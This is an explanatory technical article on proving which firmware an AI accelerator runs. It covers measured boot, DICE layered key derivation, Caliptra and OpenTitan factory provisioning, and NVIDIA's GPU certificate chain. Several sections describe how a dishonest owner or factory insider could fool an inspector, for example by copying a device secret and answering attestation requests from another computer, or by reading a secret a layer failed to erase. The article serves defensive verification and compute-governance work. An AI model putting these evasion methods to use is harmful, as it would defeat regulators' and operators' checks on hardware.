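# Attesting AI accelerator firmware with layered device identity and measured boot

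## What firmware attestation does and the concepts it needs

Firmware attestation lets a chip prove which firmware it is running by giving a signed statement to another party, called the verifier, who checks it. Firmware is the software stored on or loaded into a chip that controls the chip's hardware, and its maker can usually replace it after the chip is sold. The verifier can be in another country and need not trust the people who run the machine.

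Suppose a company tells an inspector that a GPU in its data center, one of the processors that train and run most AI models, has an approved firmware release. The company may have a reason to lie, for example if the approved release limits what the chip can do and an older one does not. The inspector can't check the claim by looking at the card, because cards with different firmware look the same. The version number the card reports isn't reliable either, because whoever replaced the firmware could also have made it return the expected number. The inspector needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word or on the firmware being checked.

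### What the firmware controls

An AI accelerator (a chip built or adapted for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU) contains several small processors that run their own firmware, in addition to the ones that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the company's driver documentation, describes a GPU System Processor (GSP) that takes over initializing and managing the GPU from the driver on the host computer. NVIDIA publishes little beyond that. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 MLSys conference paper, Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out more by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU and by reading the company's patents. They describe the GSP as the GPU's control plane and found that it also negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the GPU and a customer's virtual machine. Another processor, SEC2, appears to isolate the protected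 region of GPU memory, wipe it after use and produce the attestation report, although an NVIDIA talk attributed the attestation to a different processor.

So the firmware does more than keep the chip running. Much of the chip's security lives in it.

Makers keep firmware replaceable because they expect to find mistakes in it. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft paper on securing small connected devices, attributes the need for frequent updates to faster product cycles, gradual refinement and the steady arrival of new security research. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind most of the standards in this field, takes the same view of AI hardware. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says the only workable strategy is to ship the best code available, find the bugs that testing missed, fix them and verify that the fixes took effect. Code etched permanently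 into silicon can't be fixed this way. Gu and colleagues note that the GSP's firmware is easy to update because NVIDIA distributes it with its driver.

That flexibility also means that a feature held in firmware is only as reliable as one's knowledge of which firmware is loaded. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed firmware that would stop an AI chip from computing unless its owner held an unused license from a regulator, and pointed out that an attacker who could load other firmware would bypass the mechanism entirely. The same weakness applies to the location checks that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests putting in chip firmware to discourage smuggling. Regulators are not the only ones at risk. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium warned that attackers who tamper with the firmware and software underneath an AI model could bias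 its output, for instance toward writing insecure code (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

### Hashes, signatures and derived keys

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or its configuration, taken before the firmware runs. A verifier compares this measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that a given release should produce.

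A matching hash identifies the firmware but doesn't show what it does. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash is meaningful to a customer only when it is tied to something like an audit, or to a published copy of the code that others can inspect.

The verifier also needs a way to detect whether a measurement was altered before it arrived, and that takes a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps one secret (the private key) and gives the other away (the public key). The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. If an owner edits one digit of a signed measurement, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true, so it matters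 a lot where a chip keeps its private key and which code can use it.

The verifier also needs to know whose key made a signature, since an owner could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign anything with it. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. A chip maker can sign a certificate for each chip's key, or sign one for an intermediate key that in turn signs the chips' certificates. The verifier follows the signatures back up this chain until it reaches a trust anchor, which is a public key it already holds and has decided to trust.

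Key derivation, the last of these tools, makes new keys out of old ones. A derivation function takes a secret $S$ and some other input $x$ and returns a new key:

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}(S, x)$$

The same inputs always give the same key, and a different $x$ gives an unrelated key. The function is one-way, so someone who steals $K$ cannot recover $S$. If $x$ is a measurement of firmware, changing the firmware changes the chip's keys. This is the idea behind the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE).

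### Secure boot and measured boot

Chips use these tools at startup in two ways that people often confuse. In secure boot, the chip refuses to run firmware that lacks an accepted signature. In measured boot, the chip records a measurement of each piece of firmware as it loads, so that others can judge the firmware later.

NVIDIA's recent GPUs do the former at several stages. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot by the time the host's driver loads. Gu and colleagues describe how the FSP then checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before launching it. GSP firmware that NVIDIA has not signed should therefore not run.

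A chip maker might sign and publish release A, and later release B, which adds a limit on how the chip may be used. An owner who dislikes the limit can stay on A. Secure boot will start the chip with either release because both signatures are valid, so an inspector who knows only that secure boot succeeded cannot tell which one is running. With measured boot, the chip hashes the firmware before starting it and includes the hash, in this case A's, in a signed report. The inspector can compare that hash with the reference value for B and see that they don't match.

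Measured boot would not have stopped the owner from running A, because it only records what runs and leaves the decision to others. The maker can also address the problem through secure boot, by having the chip store a minimum version number and refuse anything older. But then the inspector has to know that this particular chip's minimum has been raised, and Petrie recommends using attestation to find out.

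Something similar happened in 2021, with a driver rather than chip firmware. NVIDIA had limited cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 3060 graphics card, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, a company spokesman had said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and BIOS prevented the limit's removal. In March the company released a developer driver that mistakenly included internal code lifting the limit in some configurations. The protection relied on signature checks, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* noted that this driver was a signed, legitimate NVIDIA product. Some miners apparently also needed a modified BIOS, but Tom's Hardware did not in its own test. Firmware measurements alone would have missed the change because it was in the driver. Measuring the driver would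 have distinguished it from the ordinary release, which checking the signature could not do.

In measured boot, each stage has to measure the next one before starting it, because firmware that measured itself could record whatever its author liked. The weak spot is the first stage, which has nothing before it to measure it. Measured boot therefore depends on a root of trust, the hardware and permanent code whose correct behavior everything else relies on and nothing else checks. Designers try to make the root of trust small. England and colleagues wanted theirs to do little more than compute a hash, because they thought code that simple could realistically be free of exploitable bugs.

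### Who vouches for what

In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that has to prove something. It produces evidence, which for a GPU consists of signed measurements and their certificates. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result, for example by sending a confidential model to the GPU or by counting the GPU as compliant.

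The verifier can't judge a device from the evidence alone. It needs an endorser, normally the manufacturer, to vouch that the device can measure and sign securely. A typical endorsement is a certificate for a key inside the hardware. The verifier also needs someone to supply the reference values. NVIDIA does both for its own GPUs. One organization may well hold several roles. For example, a customer who rents a GPU often runs the verifier inside the rented virtual machine and is also the relying party.

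Attestation results can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives the result, and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice.

In either case, the relying party needs something to grant or withhold. The Trusted Computing Group says that verifiers that write their findings to a log nobody reads have no effect on security. A regulator has to find its own consequence for failed attestation, but confidential computing supplies one automatically. Confidential computing runs work in a hardware-isolated environment that can be attested and that the machine's operator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU releases the session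 keys for protected work only after the attestation chain validates.

### Honest owners and hostile ones

How much all this is worth depends heavily on who the adversary is.

In the easier case, the owner is honest and fears intruders. A cloud company worries that someone will break into its servers and plant altered firmware that survives a reinstallation of the operating system. The company wants to detect such changes, and it can lock the building, run the verifier itself, keep a list of every chip it bought and pull a suspicious card out of the rack. Eclypsium's warning is about this case, and engineers first designed attestation mostly for situations like it.

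In the harder case, as in the inspector's problem, the owner is the adversary. The owner has administrator rights over the host, can install any firmware the chip will accept, and can keep the chip on a bench for as long as an attack takes. Customers who rent GPUs under confidential computing already assume much of this about the company they rent from. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's system, the adversary may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, update the GPU's firmware, physically remove the GPU, and tamper with the traffic to and from it. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes denial of service, so a host can always switch the GPU off or refuse to pass on a report.

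Birkholz and colleagues also allow for a hostile customer. In one of their use cases, a manufacturer wants to keep the machine learning model inside its devices secret from attackers, potentially including the people who bought the devices. They warn that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device in someone else's hands. One remedy they mention is for owners to run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices they own. This works for the cloud company but not for the inspector, who would be relying on the inspected party to vouch for its own hardware.

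An inspector must therefore rely on the manufacturer's endorsement and on the difficulty of breaking into chips. Petrie concedes that a firmware-based scheme on existing chips is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for a large data center, where cheating on one GPU gains the owner little, but it is much weaker if the owner can use a single extracted secret to fake reports for many chips.

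### From the TPM to DICE

The older technology is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a component that stores measurements of what a computer has loaded and signs them on request. The Trusted Computing Group standardized it. The first TPMs were dedicated chips, and later versions moved into other chips or into firmware. England and colleagues identified two cases where a TPM was unsuitable. The smallest devices could not accommodate its cost and power use, and the TPM itself, a complex piece of software that needs updates in the field, was unlikely to have a second TPM to help it recover from a compromise. In April 2016 they published RIoT (for "Robust Internet-of-Things"), which needs no separate security processor because it derives fresh keys at each stage of boot. The Trusted Computing Group's hardware specification for DICE is dated December 2016. Dennis Mattoon, a co-author of the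 RIoT paper who chaired the group's DICE work, called RIoT the first production implementation of a DICE architecture in Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products*. The Trusted Computing Group now presents DICE as usable with or without a TPM, and its listed uses extend beyond small devices to the identity of components inside larger systems, a category that includes GPUs in servers.

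Attesting a chip starts in the factory, where the maker gives it a secret and certifies an identity based on that secret. At each boot, the chip either derives keys from its firmware, as DICE does, or records measurements in registers for later signing, as a TPM does. Accelerators combine elements of both. A verifier then has to collect and check the evidence, and somebody has to decide which firmware is authorized. Each firmware update changes the measurements, and the chip should then stop accepting the old release. Once all of this works, a relying party can ask what a valid report leaves unproved, and a regulator can ask whether to base rules on it.

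## Giving each chip a secret and a certified identity

Anyone can copy a serial number, so to prove which chip it is, a chip needs a secret that no other chip holds and a certificate for a public key derived from that secret. The manufacturer arranges both before the chip ships. It generates a random value, the Unique Device Secret (UDS), stores it permanently in the chip, and lets only the earliest boot stage read it. The chip derives a first key pair from the UDS and outputs the public key. A certificate authority (CA), whoever holds the key that signs certificates, then signs a certificate for that public key.

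The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets requirements for the unique device secret (UDS). Each UDS must be statistically unique and unrelated to any other. It must also be long enough, because no key that the chip derives from it can be stronger than the UDS itself. Hardware must block access to the UDS before the next piece of code runs and keep it blocked until the chip resets. A designer can do this, for example, with memory that can be read only once per boot or by running the first stage on a separate processor. If someone opens the chip's debug port, an attempt to read the UDS must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros.

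The lock matters because a manufacturer can replace most of the code that runs later. Firmware that could read the UDS could compute any other firmware's keys and sign reports that appear to come from it.

### Who could ever know the secret

The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers create the UDS in any way that meets these conditions. Depending on the method, the manufacturer or the owner may know it.

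One method is to inject the secret from outside the chip. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip and, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the first open-source silicon project to reach commercial availability. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a server on the factory floor that generates the chip's secrets and has a hardware security module (HSM) attached, a tamper-resistant box for holding keys. The server encrypts the secrets for one particular chip and passes them to the test equipment, which loads them onto the chip. The test equipment handles only ciphertext, but the server briefly held the secrets, so anyone who controlled it could have kept a copy.

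OpenTitan also supports on-chip generation, in which the chip draws the secret from its own source of randomness and exports only the public key, so no machine outside the chip has to hold the secret. The buyer instead has to trust the chip's random number generator and the code that runs during this step. In OpenTitan's flow, the tester loads that code onto the chip, which checks its signature before running it. Anyone who can sign such code could make it export the secret along with the public key. A weak generator is harder to detect, because its output may look random and still be guessable.

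A third method derives the secret from physical variation in the silicon. No two chips are identical at the scale of single transistors, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function turns the differences into a number. Some designs read the values that memory cells take at power-on. Nobody chooses the number, and the chip keeps no stored copy for an attacker to read while the power is off. The readings are noisy, though, so the chip has to store correction data. If the readings drift too far with age or temperature, the chip loses its identity. Nobody outside the chip has to know the secret, but code that runs on the chip during setup could leak it.

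A verifier can't distinguish between chips made in these different ways. Each has a key and a valid certificate, and neither shows whether a factory server once held the secret. A buyer who wants to know has to check the maker's design documents or ask an auditor.

### Caliptra's manufacturing flow

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into data-center chips, including GPUs. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware consortium, maintains it. The Caliptra 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors. It also lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips.

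CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a chip is set up in the factory. The chip reaches the tester with every fuse at zero. Fuses are one-time memory, so the factory can change a bit from 0 to 1 but not back. Because they record the chip's lifecycle stage as well as its secrets, a chip can only move forward, from testing to manufacturing to production. The tester unlocks the chip, checks that it works and programs the password-like tokens that later transitions require. It then moves the chip into the manufacturing state, the only one in which the UDS fuses can be programmed.

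There the tester sets a request bit. Caliptra's ROM, its permanent boot code, confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state, reads 512 bits from the chip's own random number generator and passes them on to be burned into the fuses. The 2.0 specification also lets an outside machine, such as an HSM, supply the bits. The 2.1 draft, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, adds the option of mixing the two sources. If the mixing is sound, a technician who copied the outside machine's value still wouldn't know the secret, and people outside the factory couldn't guess it even if the chip's generator were faulty. The factory can then write-lock these fuses so that nobody can change the secret, although a later owner can erase it when scrapping the chip.

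Next the tester prompts Caliptra to generate a certificate signing request, a message that contains the new public key. Caliptra adds an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the same key can compute. The tester sends both to an HSM, which checks the HMAC and signs the certificate, and the chip then moves to the production state. Caliptra 1.0 lacked this check, so an attacker between the chip and the HSM could substitute a request containing their own key and receive a genuine certificate for it.

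The fuses hold an encrypted seed that only Caliptra's hardware has the key to decrypt. At power-on, the hardware reconstructs the UDS from this seed, uses it and erases it at once. Even the ROM cannot read the resulting keys and can only direct the hardware to use them. If someone unlocks debugging, the hardware substitutes a well-known dummy value. An attacker who reads the fuses under a microscope therefore gets ciphertext, which is useless without the decryption key. But the specification's list of threats refers to a "class" key, which suggests that many chips share it, and CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to ask whether anyone involved in injecting secrets could use that key to recover them.

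### The maker's identity and the owner's

The key pair that Caliptra derives from the UDS is the chip's IDevID, or initial device identity. The vendor's CA certifies it with a certificate that expires at the end of the year 9999, and the chip can't get another IDevID. Someone who steals the UDS before delivery, say from a factory server, can derive the IDevID private key and impersonate the chip for as long as it is in service.

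Caliptra's remedy is a second identity, the LDevID (locally significant device identity), which also depends on random values added by the owner. The chip has 32 bytes of spare fuses for these values, called "field entropy". When installing the chip, the owner instructs it to program these fuses. After the next reset, the chip derives its LDevID from both the UDS and the field entropy, so a thief who copied only the UDS can't compute it. The IDevID key signs the LDevID certificate. The owner records that certificate and from then on accepts the chip's later keys only if their certificates chain back to it.

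This leaves the first registration vulnerable. A thief who has the UDS can sign a false LDevID certificate with the real IDevID key, so the owner needs other evidence that the certificate came from the chip in front of them, such as having read it over a direct connection. The number of fuses is also limited, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to be able to program all of them, or even any. OpenTitan similarly separates a Creator Identity from an Owner Identity, but its *Ownership Transfer* document avoids the shortage by having the chip generate a fresh random secret for each new owner.

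Field entropy protects an honest owner against a dishonest supply chain, but it does much less for the inspector from the previous section. An owner who had bought a copy of the UDS and chosen the field entropy could derive the LDevID and use it on any computer. For field entropy to help the inspector, the inspector would have to control how it was written into the fuses and keep the owner from learning it.

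### NVIDIA's chain of five certificates

NVIDIA's GPUs follow a similar pattern under different names. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues reconstruct a chain of five certificates that rests on a Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burns into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing.

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | This GPU's Device Identity Key | The GPU |
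| Device identity | This GPU's Device Identity Key | The provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The CA key that signs for individual GPUs | The model key | The driver |
| Model | The CA key one level further up | The root key | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top key | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row guards against a compromised driver, which could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The provisioner and model certificates can safely come from the driver because altering them would break a signature that leads to the verifier's own root. A verifier can check its copy of a root against the maker's published fingerprint. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives such fingerprints for the switch trays in its Vera Rubin systems.

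This chain has no equivalent of an LDevID. Someone who obtained a GPU's Device Identity Key could sign an attestation certificate for a key of their own, and reports signed with that key would pass verification until NVIDIA revoked the GPU's identity.

Revoking a certificate means announcing that nobody should trust it any more, even though its signature is still valid. NVIDIA runs an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) server that reports whether a certificate has been revoked, and Gu and colleagues observed the verifier querying it for each certificate in the chain. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a request identifies the certificate and can include a nonce, a random number that the response should repeat. Without a nonce, an attacker could replay an old response from before the revocation. The sample command in that documentation turns the nonce off and skips verification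 of the response, so it does not show how to check that the response can be trusted. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of what its attestation results contain, includes whether the nonce matched and whether the response was valid, at least for the certificates behind the driver's reference values. It also includes a warning for when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold.

A verifier can only partly avoid relying on NVIDIA's servers. Intel offers a local component that checks GPU evidence for its Trust Authority service, but it still gets revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that caches the revocation data on the customer's premises, for sites cut off from the internet. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate after the cache was last refreshed, that GPU will still pass attestation there.

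### Failures that leave no trace

Revocation only helps once somebody notices a problem, and some problems in the factory are invisible afterwards. Suppose a technician copies one GPU's secret during provisioning and later sells the copy to the GPU's owner. The copy produces the same keys as the chip, so examining the chip, its certificates or its reports will not reveal the theft. A verifier that compares reports from many sites might notice one identity in two places at once. But the owner can avoid this by keeping the real GPU away from the verifier and using an ordinary computer with the copied secret to answer every request.

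A certificate issued to a fake device is easier to find. Someone could get the CA to sign a key generated on a laptop, and a verifier that checks only signatures would accept the certificate. But the cheat has to show the certificate to use it, so an auditor can ask where it came from. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* suggests that a chip's identification number could encode its wafer lot and its position on the wafer, and OpenTitan's provisioning server sends every certificate it issues to a registry. An auditor could compare that registry with the foundry's record of the chips it made and the test company's record of the ones that worked. A certificate for a chip that failed testing, or two certificates for one chip, would need an explanation. The registry would also show if someone had injected one secret into several chips, because their certificates would all contain the same public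 key.

Theft of the CA's signing key is harder to detect, since the thief can sign certificates elsewhere and leave nothing in the factory's logs. A revocation check might well miss such a certificate, because nobody would know to revoke it. A verifier that accepts only certificates listed in the registry would reject it. Caliptra has no general revocation service for LDevID certificates, so CHIPS Alliance similarly recommends that owners either keep a list of the ones they accept or revoke a CA further up the chain.

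These records are more trustworthy if the company that keeps them can't cheat alone. A foundry makes the wafers, and often a different company packages and tests the chips. OpenTitan trusts neither with the chips' secrets or the CA's signing keys, and chips are locked while they travel between the two. On the factory floor, only the HSM server handles secrets. Before the server injects a secret or certifies a key, the chip must authenticate itself with a key it shares with the server. OpenTitan leaves the details of this step out of its public document but states the main assumption behind it, which is that the foundry does not collude with the packaging and test company. If they did collude, they could presumably get a certificate for a fake chip.

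Caliptra's specification puts post-manufacture testing and the factory's operational security out of scope and leaves them to the vendor, so a buyer can't tell from the presence of Caliptra in a chip how carefully the factory handled the secret. An outside auditor can inspect the HSM's logs, reconcile the counts and watch chips go through the line, but has to do so while production is running, because no later audit can establish that nobody copied a secret. Generating secrets on the chip makes the auditor's job easier. If the boot code is public, the auditor can review its method of creating the secret once, and then mainly has to confirm that the manufactured chips match the design and that nobody loaded other code during setup.

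### When the chipmaker runs the certificate authority

NVIDIA certifies its own GPUs, so a verifier has to trust it to keep the signing keys safe, certify only real GPUs, and answer truthfully about revocation. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* states that the identity keys in its GB200 switch systems are known only to the components that use them, but a verifier has to take the company's word for this. No technical barrier stops the holder of the root key from certifying a key on a laptop. A government with power over the chipmaker could order it to do so, which matters a great deal if the verifier is in a rival state.

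The trust extends to individual factories. For the TPMs in NVIDIA's switch trays, a central service manages the root key, headquarters holds an intermediate key, and each manufacturing facility has its own issuing keys (NVIDIA, *TPM Certificates*, 2026). The provisioner certificate in the GPU chain probably serves a similar purpose. If one facility's key is stolen, NVIDIA can revoke it without replacing the root key, but genuine chips certified with it will then fail verification too. The TPM's manufacturer also separately certifies another key inside each TPM, which gives a second check that the GPU chain lacks.

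A large operator can limit how long it has to trust the vendor. The Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, has drafted a specification under which an operator issues its own certificate for each device on arrival and relies on the vendor's CA only then. Someone who later steals the vendor's signing key can pass off new devices as genuine, but can't impersonate those already registered. If the operator certifies the LDevID, a UDS copied in the factory isn't enough to impersonate a registered device either.

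Support for this varies even among NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* says customers can add their own certificate chains to that network adapter, but the company supports only its own certificates on the external root-of-trust chips covered by its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

The Open Compute Project's draft also allows one device to carry certificates from several parties, so a regulator and an operator could in principle each certify the same GPU. The regulator would still have to rely on the maker's certificate when it first certified the GPU, and on nobody having copied the secret before then.

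## Deriving keys from each firmware layer with DICE

DICE ties a chip's keys to its firmware by deriving a new secret at each stage of boot from the previous stage's secret and a measurement of the code that runs next. Altered firmware therefore receives different keys and can't sign with the keys of the firmware it replaced. If the chip derived a key from its UDS alone, the key would identify only the chip, and the owner could replace the firmware without changing the key or invalidating its certificate.

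### From the UDS to the first firmware's secret

After a reset, only the DICE, which is usually permanent boot code, can read the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group requires the DICE to do the following before any other firmware runs:

1. Measure the first piece of firmware, optionally along with hardware state and configuration.
2. Combine the measurement with the UDS in a one-way function. The result is the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).
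3. Lock the UDS and erase any traces of it from memory.
4. Put the CDI where only the measured firmware can reach it, and start that firmware.

The usual one-way function for step 2 is an HMAC, with the UDS as its key:

$$\mathrm{CDI}_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{UDS},\ H(\mathrm{FMC}))$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and FMC is the first firmware to run after the DICE. The specification also allows a plain hash of the two values joined end to end:

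$$\mathrm{CDI}_0 = H(\mathrm{UDS} \parallel H(\mathrm{FMC}))$$

The manufacturer can use either an HMAC or a plain hash, since the choice doesn't affect whether the chip works with other products. The HMAC protects the UDS better because it provides as many bits of security as the hash's output has, while the plain hash provides only about half as many. With SHA-256, the HMAC provides 256 bits and the plain hash roughly 128.

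FMC used to stand for "first mutable code". The Trusted Computing Group now calls it "first measured code", because some chips keep this code in ROM, which can't be changed. The old name is still used elsewhere, which can be confusing. The Open Compute Project points out that in Caliptra the first measured code is the ROM, while Caliptra's own documents use FMC for the first firmware that can change. A chip's identity is more stable if the first measured code is in ROM, because the first CDI then stays the same for the chip's whole life. If that code is ordinary firmware, updating it changes the CDI and every key that depends on it.

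### Repeating the step for later layers

Firmware usually loads in several stages, or layers. Each layer does for the next one what the DICE did for the first. It measures the next layer and mixes the measurement with its own secret, as the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) describes:

$$\mathrm{CDI}_{n+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{CDI}_n,\ H(\text{layer } n+1))$$

A toy version with small numbers makes the effect visible. It replaces the HMAC with

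$$f(a, b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 997$$

where $a$ is the current secret, $b$ is the next layer's measurement, and "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. **This function is insecure and only illustrates the steps.**

Suppose a chip's UDS is 123, and its two firmware layers have the measurements 45 and 200. Dividing 31 × 123 + 17 × 45 = 4578 by 997 leaves a remainder of 590, which is the first secret. The second is $f(590, 200) = 753$. The table compares this chip with one whose first layer has changed, and with another chip that runs the original firmware.

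| Case | UDS | Layer 0 measurement | Layer 0 secret | Layer 1 measurement | Layer 1 secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 45 | 590 | 200 | 753 |
| Layer 0 changed | 123 | 46 | 607 | 200 | 283 |
| Another chip | 124 | 45 | 621 | 200 | 717 |

Layer 1 is identical in all three rows, yet its secret differs each time. An attacker who alters layer 0 therefore can't keep the keys of the layers above it, even by leaving those layers untouched. Changing a layer doesn't affect the layers below it, so if only layer 1 changes, layer 0 still gets 590.

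The toy function is insecure partly because it is easy to invert. Someone who knows the secret 590 and the measurement 45, which is usually public, can compute 193 × (590 − 17 × 45) mod 997 and get 123, the UDS. An HMAC can't be inverted this way, so firmware that knows its own CDI and measurement still can't work out the UDS.

### Why each layer must erase its secret

Suppose the owner of the original chip replaces layer 1 with altered firmware whose measurement is 300. Layer 0 measures it correctly and gives it the secret $f(590, 300) = 459$. But if layer 0 has left its own secret, 590, in memory, the altered firmware can read it and compute the genuine firmware's secret, $f(590, 200) = 753$. It can then sign with the keys derived from that secret.

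*Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in general terms. Malicious code can hide from the verifier if it obtains a state from before its own measurement was added. Each layer therefore has to destroy the old secret before starting the code it has just measured.

Erasing memory isn't enough if the old layer keeps running. *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed specification from Pigweed, an open-source firmware project at Google, also forbids a layer from offering the next layer a service that uses the old secret. Otherwise the altered firmware could request the key that belongs to measurement 200. A hypervisor stays active while it runs several virtual machines, so it has to keep its secret from all of them the whole time.

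A programming error can still leak a CDI. Whoever obtains it can compute the secrets of all later layers on that chip, for any firmware, and can impersonate the chip from another computer. As with a stolen UDS, the theft doesn't show in the reports. The Trusted Computing Group suggests updating the leaking firmware, since the new release has a new measurement and therefore a new CDI. The thief can still pose as the old release, so the update only helps if verifiers stop accepting that release.

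Keeping secrets away from ordinary firmware can reduce the risk. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025) announced the DICE Protection Environment, an isolated component that generates and handles the keys, so ordinary firmware no longer has to be trusted with those steps.

### From a secret to a certified key pair

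A CDI must stay secret, so the chip derives a key pair from it and sends the verifier the public key. In Pigweed's recipe, a key derivation function turns the CDI and the label "Key Pair" into a 32-byte seed. For Ed25519, the signature scheme Pigweed recommends, the seed can serve directly as the private key. The derivation uses no fresh randomness, so the same chip with the same firmware and settings gets the same key pair at every boot.

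Some products have to generate keys differently. FIPS 140-3, the U.S. government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires keys to come from an approved random bit generator, and not every chip can restart its generator from the same seed at each boot. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) lets such a chip generate the key pair once and store it, for example encrypted under a second key that the chip recomputes from the CDI at each boot. Altered firmware computes the wrong decryption key and can't recover the private key. Without a link like this to the CDI, new firmware could keep using the old firmware's key.

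A verifier also needs a reason to accept the new public key, and the previous layer supplies it by signing a certificate. Pigweed's recipe for the first step works as follows:

1. The DICE measures the firmware and computes its CDI.
2. It derives a key pair from the UDS. The manufacturer has already certified this public key in the factory.
3. It locks the UDS.
4. It derives the firmware's key pair from the CDI.
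5. With the UDS-derived private key, it signs a certificate for the firmware's public key.
6. It destroys the UDS-derived private key.
7. It starts the firmware and passes on the CDI and the certificate.

Each later layer repeats this with its own CDI in place of the UDS, producing a chain of certificates from the manufacturer down to the last layer. Each layer signs the next layer's certificate before that layer starts. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, which describes how Android adopted DICE, notes that this order prevents any stage from escaping measurement by forging its own certificate.

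Pigweed reserves CDI-derived keys for signing certificates. To sign reports, a layer creates a separate attestation key and certifies it with its CDI-derived key. The last layer's certificate can forbid that layer from certifying further layers.

The certificates made on the chip rarely expire. A chip seldom has a trustworthy clock at this point in the boot, so Pigweed sets the end date to the last second of the year 9999, the same date Caliptra's factory certificate uses. A certificate for a firmware release with a known flaw therefore looks valid indefinitely unless someone revokes it or the verifier's policy rejects it.

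### Implicit attestation

A verifier can use these keys to check a chip and its firmware without reading any measurements. If it knows which public key the chip has when running approved firmware, it can send the chip a random number to sign. Only that chip with that firmware can derive the matching private key, so a valid signature identifies both. The Trusted Computing Group described this method, called implicit attestation, in a 2018 reference document.

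For example, the inspector from the first section could watch a GPU boot with release B and record its public key. If the owner later goes back to the older release A, the GPU derives a different key and can't produce signatures that match the recorded one. The inspector can detect the change without knowing the hash of either release.

However, the inspector needs the right public key for every chip. Nobody can calculate it from the firmware file alone, because it also depends on the chip's UDS. Somebody has to start each chip with each approved release and record the public key, or have the chip compute the new key before an update. For 10,000 GPUs and five releases, that means up to 50,000 public keys.

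A certificate can replace the recorded list. The Open Compute Project describes a company that rents a device and issues its own certificate for one of the device's keys. This approves the measurements that went into the key, such as the hash of the first firmware and the owner's configuration. If either changes, the device can no longer use the certified key. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and warns that it is reversible, because restoring the old firmware restores the old key and the certificate works again. If the company learns that the firmware it approved has a security hole, it must revoke the certificate, because an attacker could reinstall that firmware.

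Implicit attestation also reveals little when it fails. An unfamiliar key could mean a routine update, a changed setting, malicious firmware or a different chip. The verifier can't tell which layer changed, and has nothing to look up in a list of known releases.

Ozga and colleagues distinguish the certificate version of DICE from a simpler form without key pairs, in which the chip proves that it holds the derived secret itself. If the verifier checks this proof with its own copy of the secret, it can also forge one. That risk might be acceptable to a company checking its own sensors, but an inspector who could fabricate a GPU's answers would have trouble convincing anyone else that the GPU had failed the check.

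### Explicit attestation and DiceTcbInfo

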